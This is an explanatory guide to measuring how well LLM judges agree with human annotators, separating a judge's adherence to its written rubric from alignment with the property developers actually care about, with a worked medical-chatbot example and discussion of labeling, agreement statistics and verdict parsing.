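# Measuring how well an LLM judge agrees with human annotators: instruction following and task alignment

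## What an LLM judge is and what is compared with the human labels

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, given a prompt with instructions for grading another system's output. Some papers call it an LLM evaluator, autograder or autorater. Developers use one when there is too much output for people to read and no simple program can check it, as with thousands of chatbot replies or news summaries. Before relying on the grades, developers usually have people label a sample of the same items and count how often the judge's grades match the human labels.

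That count mixes whether the judge followed its prompt with whether its grades match people's judgments of the property the developer cares about. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other, and the remedies differ. If the judge ignores a good instruction, the developer needs another model or another way of prompting it. A better model won't help if the judge is already following a poor instruction, because it will only follow that instruction more closely.

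### What goes in and what comes out

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as a formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the item to grade, C is the context around it (usually a prompt template), ⊕ joins the two into one text, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. The model only generates text, so a small program normally extracts the grade by looking for an agreed word or number. This grade is the verdict, written J.

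An LLM judge consists of both a model and its prompt. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models graded medical chatbot replies, uses "LLM Judge" for a model paired with a particular rubric, so one model under three rubrics counts as three judges. An agreement figure therefore applies to the model and prompt that were tested together, and a developer who rewords the prompt has a new judge to check against the human labels.

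Three formats cover most uses:

- **Pass or fail.** The judge answers a yes-or-no question about one item. A template that Gu and colleagues reprint asks whether an article supports a given sentence.
- **Numerical score.** The judge rates one item on a scale, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, sometimes with a description of what earns each number.
- **Choice between two answers.** The judge sees two answers to the same question and names the better one. Many prompts also allow a tie, and some separate "both good" from "both bad".

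Each format has drawbacks. Comparing every pair of systems quickly becomes expensive, since six chatbots already make fifteen pairs. Scores avoid that, but they can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the developer changes the judge's underlying model. A score also needs a cut-off before it can serve as a pass-or-fail verdict, and moving the cut-off can change the verdict on the same answer. DeLucia and colleagues counted a reply as complete if it scored at least 4 on their five-point scale.

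### Why people check the verdicts

The practice took its present form in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The study collected answers from six chatbots to the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which answers they preferred. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. A year later, on the harder answer pairs of *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge built on the newer GPT-4o scored about 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Developers have since replaced these models, but LLM judges are still graded against people.

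Researchers still compare LLM judges with human labels because good agreement on one task does little to predict agreement on the next. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran 11 models on 20 datasets that already had human labels. They measured agreement on categorical labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on one collection of answer pairs and 0.01 on medical safety. They recommend validating a judge against human labels for the specific task before using it.

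Using more LLM judges is no substitute for comparing them with human labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an editor model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most, without using any human labels. On a set of news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another then rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement met the thresholds Han and Kim had set in advance.

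A judge's convincing explanation does not show that people agree with its verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human preferences in seven languages and found that a judge's reasons can fully support its verdict even when people prefer the other answer.

*TAF-MED* (2026) shows roughly how such a check is now done in medicine. Two physicians labeled 1,200 chatbot responses as safe, unsafe or in between, then settled their 94 disagreements together. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, matched the physicians' final labels on 94.3% of the responses. This high figure measures agreement on final labels only, so it can't show whether the judge applied its instructions or reached the same labels some other way.

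### Two criteria and three decisions

Separating those cases takes two criteria. The *written criterion* is the rule or rubric in the judge's prompt. The *downstream criterion* is the property the developer wants to detect, which the written criterion is meant to capture. Developers often treat the two as the same because they wrote the first with the second in mind.

DeLucia and colleagues used three written criteria for one downstream criterion, whether a medical reply was incomplete. They counted a reply as incomplete if it left out information whose absence could lead a patient to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. The first rubric had three grades, for replies that left out content of great clinical significance, content of little clinical significance, or nothing. The second had five grades of potential harm. The third was a checklist of points specific to each question, scored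 by the share of points the reply covered.

None of the wordings worked well. The researchers excluded one combination of rubric and dataset in which a language model had produced the reference labels in much the same way as the judges produced theirs. In the remaining combinations, the chance that a judge scored a complete reply above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing would give 0.5. We can't tell from that range alone whether the judges misapplied the rubrics or the rubrics left out what clinicians look for.

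To tell these apart, one needs three decisions on every item:

- **J, the verdict:** the decision extracted from the judge's output.
- **R, the literal label:** the decision that a careful person reaches by applying the written criterion exactly as worded, even where the result seems wrong.
- **H, the human label:** the decision of the annotators under the downstream criterion.

R is unfamiliar, and most validation studies don't use it. It depends on the item and the wording of the prompt, not on the model, and it exists only if the wording is definite enough. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts with increasing amounts of instruction. The barest prompt asked for the quality of a response on a scale from 1 to 5. Two careful people could follow that instruction faithfully and give a 3 and a 4, so there is no single literal label. A fuller prompt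 named a quality such as "logicality", and the fullest also described what earns each score. It begins to make sense to ask whether the judge gave the score that the prompt called for only when the prompt includes that kind of description.

R and H can differ in real evaluations. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gave chatbots medical questions with the latter half of the user's final message cut off. A good reply had to point out the gap or ask a clarifying question. Some replies instead gave a conditional answer with sensible advice on when to seek help. A clinician might accept such a reply, but the yes-or-no criterion gave it no credit. A judge that marks it as inappropriate has applied the criterion correctly but may still disagree with the clinician.

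### Two levels of instruction following

For a judge, "instruction following" can mean two things. The judge follows the format instructions if it returns a usable verdict, such as PASS or FAIL when the prompt allows only those words. It follows the content instructions if its verdict is the one the written criterion requires. A judge that answers PASS to everything always uses the right format but may often give the wrong verdict.

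Task alignment is a separate matter, because it concerns the human label. Together with the link between the two criteria, this gives four quantities:

| Quantity | What it measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Valid-verdict rate | Share of items with a usable verdict | Is there a J? |
| Criterion adherence | Share of valid verdicts that match the literal label | J = R |
| Criterion fit | Share of items on which the written criterion gives the human answer | R = H |
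| Task alignment | Share of valid verdicts that match the human label | J = H |

Names vary between papers, and the same name can refer to different rows of the table. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports an "Instruction Following Rate" that counts only whether a program could read a verdict from the output, so a high rate doesn't mean that the model graded as instructed. One small model, limited to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, scored 94% on that rate but was right about 43% of the time when judging whether solutions were correct.

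For closely related format measures, *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) uses "compliance rate", Bavaresco and colleagues use "valid response rate", and Mikhailov and colleagues use "valid-verdict rate", the name least likely to be misread. But Murugadoss and colleagues use adherence to evaluation instructions to refer to the content level. They ask whether a judge's scores come from the criteria in the prompt or from the model's own preference for text like its training data.

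The levels also affect each other in the published numbers. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each unusable response with a randomly drawn label before computing agreement, and on medical safety many models wrote explanations instead of the judgment the prompt asked for. Some of the very low agreement on that task may therefore come from missing verdicts rather than wrong ones.

### Judging whether other models follow instructions

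The titles of two well-known benchmarks can also cause confusion, because both benchmarks test LLM judges rather than the models being judged. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer does what the user asked and the other does not, though it may have a more engaging tone or a neater layout. The judge has to pick the one that follows the instruction. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested 375 judges, made by combining 25 models with 15 ways of prompting them, on four human-labeled datasets, two of which came from LLMBar.

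In both benchmarks, instruction following means that the model that wrote the answer did what the user requested. In the terms used above, the score measures the judge's task alignment on this one downstream criterion, not how well the judge follows its own prompt. Liu and colleagues call the score "evaluation accuracy".

Criterion adherence and task alignment may be related. When Zeng and colleagues added general rules to a plain GPT-4 prompt, including one to put honest execution of the instruction first, accuracy on the deliberately misleading pairs rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. The rules evidently affected the verdicts, but they favored the same answers as the human labels. The result does not show what GPT-4 would have done with a rule that favored the other answer, where following the rule would mean disagreeing with the human labels.

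### An example with 400 replies

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers medical questions, and it wants to know how often the replies are dangerously incomplete. It collects 400 replies and sets up an LLM judge to grade each one PASS or FAIL.

Under the downstream criterion, H is FAIL if a clinician would say that the reply omits something the patient must know, and PASS otherwise. The written criterion in the judge's prompt is much simpler: "FAIL if the reply does not advise seeing a doctor". Every other reply gets a PASS. A developer might choose this rule because it is short and easy to check, and many of the worst replies in an early batch may have lacked such advice. But the rule only approximates the clinician's criterion, so it can pass replies the clinician would fail and fail replies the clinician would pass.

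Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to use for back pain. The chatbot suggests ibuprofen with food and says to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week. The reply advises seeing a doctor, so R is PASS. It does not mention that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the clinician's label H is FAIL.

Another user asks whether cetirizine, a common hay fever tablet, has to be taken with food. The chatbot answers that it works with or without food and that it makes some people drowsy, so the user should see how it affects them before driving. The answer does not mention a doctor, so R is FAIL. The clinician finds nothing missing for a question of this kind, so H is PASS.

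| Reply | Literal label R | Human label H | A judge that applies the written criterion | A judge that decides as the clinician would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | PASS | FAIL | PASS: matches R, not H | FAIL: matches H, not R |
| Cetirizine and food | FAIL | PASS | FAIL: matches R, not H | PASS: matches H, not R |

No verdict on replies like these can match both the literal label and the human label. Because only two verdicts are permitted, a judge that departs from the literal label automatically matches the human label, whether it detected the bleeding risk or misread the rule. An ordinary validation compares only J with H, so it would count a judge that gives the literal label as wrong on both replies and one that departs from it as right.

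The company therefore needs R and H, as well as the judge's output, for each of its 400 replies. The two labels require different annotators, because any careful reader can check whether a reply advises seeing a doctor, but only someone with clinical training can say what the patient had to be told.

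## Collecting the human labels

The company now has to label its 400 replies. Most of its labeling choices can change the agreement figure, even ones that seem administrative, such as whether annotators can see the judge's verdict.

### Choosing the items

The items should resemble those the judge will grade in use. For the company, these are the current chatbot's replies to questions from real patients, not to tidier questions written by the development team. A judge may do worse on long, rambling questions than on short, clear ones, and measuring agreement only on the short, clear ones would miss the difference.

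A purely random sample works badly when failures are rare. If one reply in fifty is dangerous, a sample of 200 contains about four dangerous replies, and a judge that passes everything still agrees with the clinicians 98% of the time. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *EUDAIMONIA*, which uses an LLM judge to check chatbot replies against nine design requirements, such as not flattering users and not hiding that the chatbot is an AI. Some requirements had only a few of the 90 replies in the first validation study, so they ran a second study with 20 replies for each requirement.

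A developer can also sample extra items from topics where failures are common, such as questions about combining medicines, and then reweight the results to match real traffic. Suppose these questions make up 10% of a service's traffic but half of the sample, and the judge matches the human labels on 70% of them and on 95% of the rest. Agreement in the sample is 82.5%, but the expected agreement in use is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 95% = 92.5%. The developer can reweight only if they recorded how each item entered the sample. The extra items should not just be replies the judge marked as failures, because such a sample would contain few of the dangerous replies that the judge misses.

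The developer then splits the items into a development set and a test set. The developer can look at the development set as often as necessary while revising the prompt, but leaves the test set untouched until the prompt is final. Replies to the same question belong in the same set, because otherwise some test questions will already have appeared in the development set.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) shows why the split matters. The study tested whether 18 LLM judges could each replace a human annotator, using five prompting techniques and 20 datasets. With the default technique, 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset passed. With each judge's best technique, 95 passed. Better prompting may explain much of the gain, but choosing the best of five results also favors a technique that happened to suit those particular items, so the real gain has to be measured on new items.

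In the running example, the development part is the early batch of replies that led to the rule about seeing a doctor. All 400 replies are test items.

### Choosing the annotators

The company needs clinicians for H, but when the downstream criterion requires less training, developers usually choose between experts and crowd workers, whom online platforms pay by the task. Crowd workers are cheaper and easier to find, and they are suitable when the rule is easy to apply or when the developer wants an ordinary reader's opinion.

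Experts need preparation too. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) hired graduates with relevant expertise and experience of similar work to score machine-written answers 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing them with reference answers. They trained the annotators on model examples, then ran a pilot of 350 tasks in which reviewers checked every task. The annotators had to reach 80% accuracy before the real labeling began.

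If the downstream criterion is what the public finds acceptable, a few experts are the wrong annotators. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that representing the spread of public opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. It cites a study of toxic language in which 641 people labelled only 15 examples. Most validation studies couldn't afford that many annotators for hundreds of items, so their labels reflect the opinions of the particular people they hired.

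### Deciding which question the annotators answer

Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive annotation, in which people give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a rule that someone else has written. To compare the two, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people and measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected statistic for more than two annotators.

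| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given only a short definition disagreed about as much as people who gave their personal view, and about much the same posts. Detailed guidelines raised agreement to a kappa of 0.78, which shows that people applied the guidelines alike, but not that the guidelines describe hate speech well.

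The clinicians who provide H need some guidance on what counts as a dangerous omission, and a definition like the one DeLucia and colleagues used, about unsafe decisions and delayed care, is a starting point. Also giving them the rubric from the judge's prompt would probably raise their agreement with one another and with the judge. But their labels would then be literal labels, and the comparison would no longer test whether the rubric captures what clinicians care about.

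The annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* worked from the judge's own rubric text, so their agreement with the judge measures something closer to criterion adherence than to task alignment. This is a sensible way to check whether the judge applies the design requirements as people would, but it does not show whether people without the rubric would object to the same replies.

The answer format also matters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forms that make annotators pick one answer with forms that let them mark every answer they find reasonable. A clinician may find both PASS and FAIL defensible for a borderline reply, and a forced choice hides this. The company could still ask for the single decision it needs for H, and add a box for "the other answer would also be reasonable". It could then check whether the judge's mismatches fall mostly on replies where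 clinicians ticked the box.

### Two labels for each item

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) came closest to collecting both R and H for the same items. They invented four simple rules, including a policy on school meals and a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and collected 2,000 images or texts for each.

One group of people answered three yes-or-no questions about features of the item, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if any feature was present. Another group saw the rule and decided directly whether the item broke it. Twenty people in each group labeled every item.

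The direct question produced fewer violations. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and online comments, and about 20 points for meals and pets. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of the individual comments and 37.8% of the individual meals. The gap remained when the researchers told another group the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes.

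Both sets of labels used the same rule, so the difference between them came from the way of asking. People seem to be more lenient when they decide whether someone has broken a rule than when they report a fact. For R, the company should ask "Does the reply advise seeing a doctor?" and let a program turn each "no" into FAIL. If it asked whether the reply deserves to fail under the rule, some readers would pass the harmless answer about cetirizine. The effect may be smaller here than in the experiment, since advice to see a doctor is easier to recognize than a "large" dog.

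For H, the company should ask the clinicians for their decision directly. A decision assembled from their answers to factual questions might differ from the one they would make about the whole reply.

| | Literal label R | Human label H |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Any careful readers | Clinicians |
| Question | Does the reply advise seeing a doctor? | Does the reply omit something the patient must know? |
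| What they don't see | The judge's verdict, H | The judge's verdict, R, the rule in the prompt |
| Likely meaning of a disagreement | A slip, or unclear wording in the rule | A slip, or a real difference of clinical opinion |

Different people should give the two labels if possible. A clinician who has just checked for advice to see a doctor may give it too much weight when choosing the second label. With a longer rubric, the readers should also note which clause decided each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators normally don't record this, so nobody can later trace a label to the guideline behind it. With the record, a developer can see whether two readers disagreed about the reply or relied on different clauses.

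The extra time depends on the rubric. If three clinicians each spend three minutes on every reply, labelling 400 replies takes them 60 hours in total. Two ordinary readers who each need half a minute per reply add less than seven hours. With a rubric of several pages, R could take as long to collect as H.

A team that can't collect both labels for every item can collect them on a random subsample. Both labels have to cover the same items, because R on some items can't be compared with H on others.

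The team should collect R for a sample of the cases where the verdict matches the human label H, as well as for cases where the two differ. A verdict can match H because it departs from R, as with the cetirizine reply. A team that collects R only for mismatches never finds these cases and overestimates how well the judge applies its prompt. It could sample the matches at a lower rate and weight the results accordingly.

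### Labeling independently and combining the labels

Several people should label each item without consulting one another. If they talk first, their agreement no longer shows how often they would reach the same decision separately. They also shouldn't see the judge's verdict. An annotator who sees FAIL next to a reply may look for a reason to fail it, and the judge's influence would then count as agreement.

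The study still needs a single R and a single H for each item, and there are three common ways to get one:

- **Majority vote** suits categories such as PASS and FAIL and needs an odd number of annotators to avoid ties. It is simple, but it treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous decision.
- **The mean** suits numerical scores. It smooths out individual slips, but a mean of 3 can come from three people who all gave a 3 or from scores of 1, 3 and 5.
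- **Adjudication** settles disagreements by discussion or by a senior expert, as the two physicians in *TAF-MED* did. It can correct plain mistakes, but a single adjudicator has a lot of influence over the hardest items.

Some teams drop items on which annotators can't agree. This usually raises the judge's score because it removes hard cases from the test, though the judge will still have to grade such cases in use. These teams should at least report how many items they removed.

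Röttger and colleagues treat disagreement differently in their two kinds of annotation, and the same distinction helps here. When readers disagree on R, someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear. For example, they may disagree about whether telling a patient to "get medical advice" counts as advising them to see a doctor. If careful readers still differ after checking the wording, the developer has learned that the prompt doesn't settle that case. When clinicians disagree on H, both may have good reasons, and more training won't necessarily bring them together. The study should keep every individual label as well as the combined one, because a majority label doesn't show how often the clinicians disagreed.

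### Human agreement as the yardstick

People disagree, so we can't expect a judge to match every human label. Evaluators usually compare the judge's agreement with humans to how well humans agree with each other on the same items. Agreement of 85% may be excellent on a task where two experts agree 85% of the time, but poor where they agree 98% of the time.

In the first *EUDAIMONIA* validation, six annotators worked in pairs, and each pair labeled 30 of the 90 replies. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The two annotators in a pair agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. In the second study, with 180 replies, the judge agreed with annotators 82.2% of the time (kappa 0.65), and annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.73).

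These averages hide large differences between requirements. On invented personal details, such as a chatbot claiming to have hobbies, annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time and the judge agreed with them 97.5% of the time. On flattery, annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70% of the time. Each figure is rough because there were only 20 replies per requirement, but a 20-point gap is large enough to take seriously. A developer who used this judge mainly to detect flattery would overestimate its reliability if they relied on the averages.

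#### Comparing like with like

Huang and colleagues compared the judge with individual annotators, and individual annotators with each other. Many studies instead compare the judge with the majority or average label from several annotators, then compare that agreement with the agreement between two individuals. This favors the judge, because a combined label contains fewer individual mistakes and is easier to match.

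Suppose three clinicians each give the right label 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of replies. The majority of the three is right 97.2% of the time, so a judge as accurate as one clinician matches the majority on about 87.8% of replies. Comparing 87.8% with 82% would make the judge look more accurate than a single clinician, although both are right 90% of the time.

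The study could also make the opposite mistake of comparing each clinician with a majority that includes that clinician's own vote. The clinicians would then score 91%, and the equally good judge would look worse.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in real data. Three people and five LLM judges scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On task quality, a rubric about checkable requirements, the judges' scores correlated at 0.418 on average with a single rater's. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.474, so the judges did somewhat worse than people. Against the average of the three raters, the judges' correlation rose to 0.519, which seems to put them ahead of people.

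Averaging alone accounts for the change. If all raters use the scale about equally widely, a correlation of r with single raters becomes

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

with the mean of k raters, where ρ is the raters' average correlation with one another. With r = 0.418, ρ = 0.474 and k = 3, this gives 0.519, the same figure that Mukherjee and colleagues measured.

They correct for this by holding out one rater and comparing both that rater and the judge with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, with smaller angles meaning closer matches. The judges were again slightly behind, at 60.7° compared with 56.4° for the held-out raters (correlations of about 0.49 and 0.55), although the best single judge, at 55.3°, did a little better than the average held-out rater. On the two more subjective rubrics, language quality and made-up content, the judges trailed people by 9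 to 11 degrees. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to a scoring pattern that the judges share with each other but not with people.

#### Tests for replacing an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, build the same idea into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items, and for categories such as PASS and FAIL it works as follows:

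1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the LLM, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
2. Count how often the LLM does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the LLM.
3. Test whether the LLM's rate is significantly higher than the person's rate minus a small allowance.
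4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance exists because an LLM costs less than a person, so an LLM that passes can be slightly worse than a human annotator but still worth using for the saving. Calderon and colleagues tried ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed with at least one prompting method.

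This test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 did not meet this requirement. In their alternative test, they repeatedly draw a random set of items with a panel of at least three human labels for each, then replace one label in each panel with the LLM's. The LLM passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human ones. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when chance-corrected agreement among the human annotators is at least 0.2, because below that they agree too little for the LLM to have much agreement to preserve.

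#### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues tested 54 LLM judges on 1,994 answers that three experts had scored. They first dropped the judges whose correlation with the experts' average score was below 0.80, which left 36. For the rest they used Cohen's kappa between individuals. The average between two experts was 0.801. They then calculated a z-score for each judge:

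z = (κ_LLM − μ_human) / σ_human

Here κ_LLM is the judge's average kappa with the three experts, μ_human is the average kappa between pairs of experts, and σ_human is the standard deviation of those kappas. Han and colleagues called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and 4 super-consistent ones.

The comparison between individuals is fair, but the categories are unreliable. Three experts form only three pairs, so σ_human is calculated from three values, and here it was small. Han and colleagues also recalculated the human average for each judge's group. As a result, GPT-4.5 counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a smaller model, Bagel-34B, counted as super-consistent with 0.804, so the kappas are more informative than the categories.

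Han and colleagues suggest that a super-consistent judge may either make fewer mistakes than a single expert or follow the majority view and ignore subtleties that lead experts to differ. The example of the three clinicians above shows that the first explanation is possible, because a judge that was always right would agree with each of them 90% of the time, while they agree with each other only 82% of the time. Determining which explanation holds requires examining the items on which the experts disagreed.

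### What to report about the labels

Readers can judge an agreement figure only if they know how the labels were collected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed reporting standard for this. The standard was written for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, but its questions about grading apply just as well to other subjects.

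When people do the grading, STREAM asks for the graders' number, qualifications and affiliations, and how the evaluators recruited them. It also asks what instructions the graders had, whether grading was blind, how many people graded each item, how the team resolved disagreements and how well the graders agreed.

When a model does the grading, STREAM asks the report to name the model, describe any changes to it and include an example of the prompt. The report should also say whether the evaluators checked the grades against human experts, against another model or not at all. If they used human experts, it should give the number of experts, their qualifications and an agreement statistic, and say whether the check covered all the items or a subset. Evaluators who didn't check the grades can still get full credit by explaining why, because STREAM assesses how complete a report is, not how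 good the evaluation was.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example answer that would satisfy STREAM. In it, three experts with doctorates in microbiology grade a random 10% of the responses (192 of 1,920), and their grades have an average rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated ones. The answer doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so a reader can't tell whether 0.8 is close to the level of agreement between experts. It also doesn't specify whether the experts used the automated grader's rubric or their own judgment. A validation report should include both, along with the exact question the annotators answered.

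## Checking that the judge returns a usable verdict

With its labels collected, the company runs the judge on all 400 replies. It first has to check how many of the outputs contain a verdict at all. The prompt allows only PASS or FAIL, but a language model can return any text, including medical advice, a refusal or an explanation that stops mid-sentence. The measure for this is the valid-verdict rate:

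valid-verdict rate = items with a permitted verdict / all items

The company's program finds a PASS or FAIL verdict in 380 of the 400 outputs, so the rate is 95%. The other 20 outputs have no J to compare with R or H, and the company has to decide how to treat them before it calculates agreement.

### From raw output to verdict

The prompt specifies an output format, the model generates text, and a program called a parser searches that text for a permitted label. If the parser finds none, it records the verdict as undefined.

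Laddha and colleagues had small language models judge whether a machine-written solution to a problem was correct, given the right answer. One prompt asked for a single word, "Correct" or "Incorrect", with a limit of ten tokens. The other asked for an explanation followed by the verdict inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a final answer, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The same parser handled both by trying six rules in order and stopping at the first that matched:

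1. **Boxed word:** "correct" or "incorrect" inside `\boxed{}`.
2. **Bold word:** CORRECT or INCORRECT in bold type.
3. **Labeled word:** a phrase such as "verdict:" or "the answer is" comes before the word.
4. **Short answer:** the response, its first line or its first word is one of the two words or starts with one.
5. **Sentence pattern:** the word appears in a phrase such as "the solution is" or "I conclude this is".
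6. **Last resort:** the parser takes whichever of the two words comes last anywhere in the text.

If one rule matches in several places, the last match counts, because a model may change its answer while explaining it. If no rule matches, the verdict is undefined.

The rules are ordered from most to least reliable. A word in a box is almost certainly the verdict, but the sixth rule is a guess and would classify "I can't call this solution correct" as Correct. Removing it would avoid such mistakes but also lower the valid-verdict rate, so the rate depends on the parser as well as the judge. A developer can record which rule produced each verdict and then read the outputs whose verdicts came from the last two rules.

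Mikhailov and colleagues chose a stricter parser for judges that had to answer A, B or Tie. It accepts small departures such as "Response A", but it doesn't infer a verdict from free text, and it rejects conflicting answers and unfilled templates. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) has its judges return a label and a probability for each option, and it treats an output as invalid if the probabilities don't add up to 1 (within 0.025) or if the label isn't the most probable option.

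The token limit also affects the rate. Some models always write out their reasoning before they answer. Laddha and colleagues tested these only with the longer limit, because the reasoning would have used up all ten tokens of the shorter one before any verdict appeared.

### Format compliance and empty outputs

A judge's output can break the required format and still contain a clear verdict, so Mikhailov and colleagues report strict format compliance separately from the valid-verdict rate. Their twelve judges compared two responses on five criteria and had to return five lines, one per criterion, with no other text. On average, 76.9% of the outputs complied, while the parser recovered 90.5% of the expected verdicts.

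Those two figures measure different things. Compliance applies to a whole output, which should contain five verdicts, so an output with one garbled line fails the strict check but still supplies four valid verdicts. However, the gap remained when the judges handled one criterion at a time, with 74.4% compliance and 91.7% valid verdicts. In that setting, Claude Sonnet 4 complied 72.9% of the time, but 99.8% of its verdicts were valid. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, complied 8.1% of the time, and 69.3% of its verdicts were valid.

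The valid-verdict rate is more useful than strict format compliance for measuring agreement, because an extra sentence does no harm if the parser can still find the verdict. Strict compliance matters when other software needs the exact format. Low compliance is also a reason to check the parser more carefully.

A judge's output can be unusable because it is correctly formatted but empty, or because it can't be read. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge computer-written code comments in five languages. The judges had to return JSON, a text format with named fields, listing any errors and giving an overall label. Some outputs were unreadable because the JSON was broken, the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit, or it refused the task. One model, gpt-oss-20b, failed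 in these ways on more than 20% of prompts.

Another judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, almost always returned readable JSON. But when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, more than 60% of its Polish outputs and more than 80% of its Dutch ones had empty fields. A program that checks only whether the JSON is readable would accept them all, and one that treats an empty error list as "no errors" would give them good grades. A verdict should therefore count as valid only if the required field contains a permitted label.

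#### The effect of the prompt's wording

Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt, which asked for the same five verdicts in different words and layouts. On the English items, Phi-4-mini's valid-verdict rate was 99.0% with the first version, 52.3% with the second and 99.8% with the third. Qwen2.5-7B's rates were 99.4%, 31.3% and 20.6%, so the third version worked best for Phi-4-mini but worst for Qwen2.5-7B. The versions differ in several ways, so we can't tell which change caused the failures.

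Failures to return a usable verdict can look like poor judgment. Mikhailov and colleagues count a missing verdict as an error, and Phi-4-mini's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to A, B and Tie, fell from 38.4 with the first version of the prompt to 17.5 with the second. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the second prompt had made the model worse at judging quality, but the model had also stopped returning nearly half of its verdicts.

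Reasoning can also appear to help because it makes a judge return valid verdicts more often. When the researchers asked for a short explanation before each of the five verdicts, the three judges with the lowest valid-verdict rates gained 7.0 points of macro-F1 on average, while their valid-verdict rate rose by 10.9 percentage points. The other nine judges had fewer missing verdicts to recover, and six of them scored lower with explanations.

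### When the parser misreads the verdict

A high valid-verdict rate shows that the parser found a label in most outputs, but the label may be the wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, describe a clear case from their own work. They asked small models trivia questions, challenged the answers, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge each final answer as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their first run gave these counts:

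| Verdict | Count |
|---|---|
| CORRECT | 190 |
| INCORRECT | 0 |
| RETRACTED | 10 |
| UNCLEAR | 0 |

The small model's initial accuracy also came out at 100%. Aamir and Bin Adil knew this was impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model gave wrong answers. Their parser searched for the letters CORRECT first, and INCORRECT contains those letters, so it recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They fixed the parser by making it match only whole words and search for INCORRECT first.

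The counts and the transcripts revealed this mistake, but the valid-verdict rate could not have, because all 200 outputs had produced a permitted label. If a less extreme error affected perhaps one verdict in twenty, the counts would still look plausible, and a developer would find the error only by comparing some raw outputs with the parsed verdicts.

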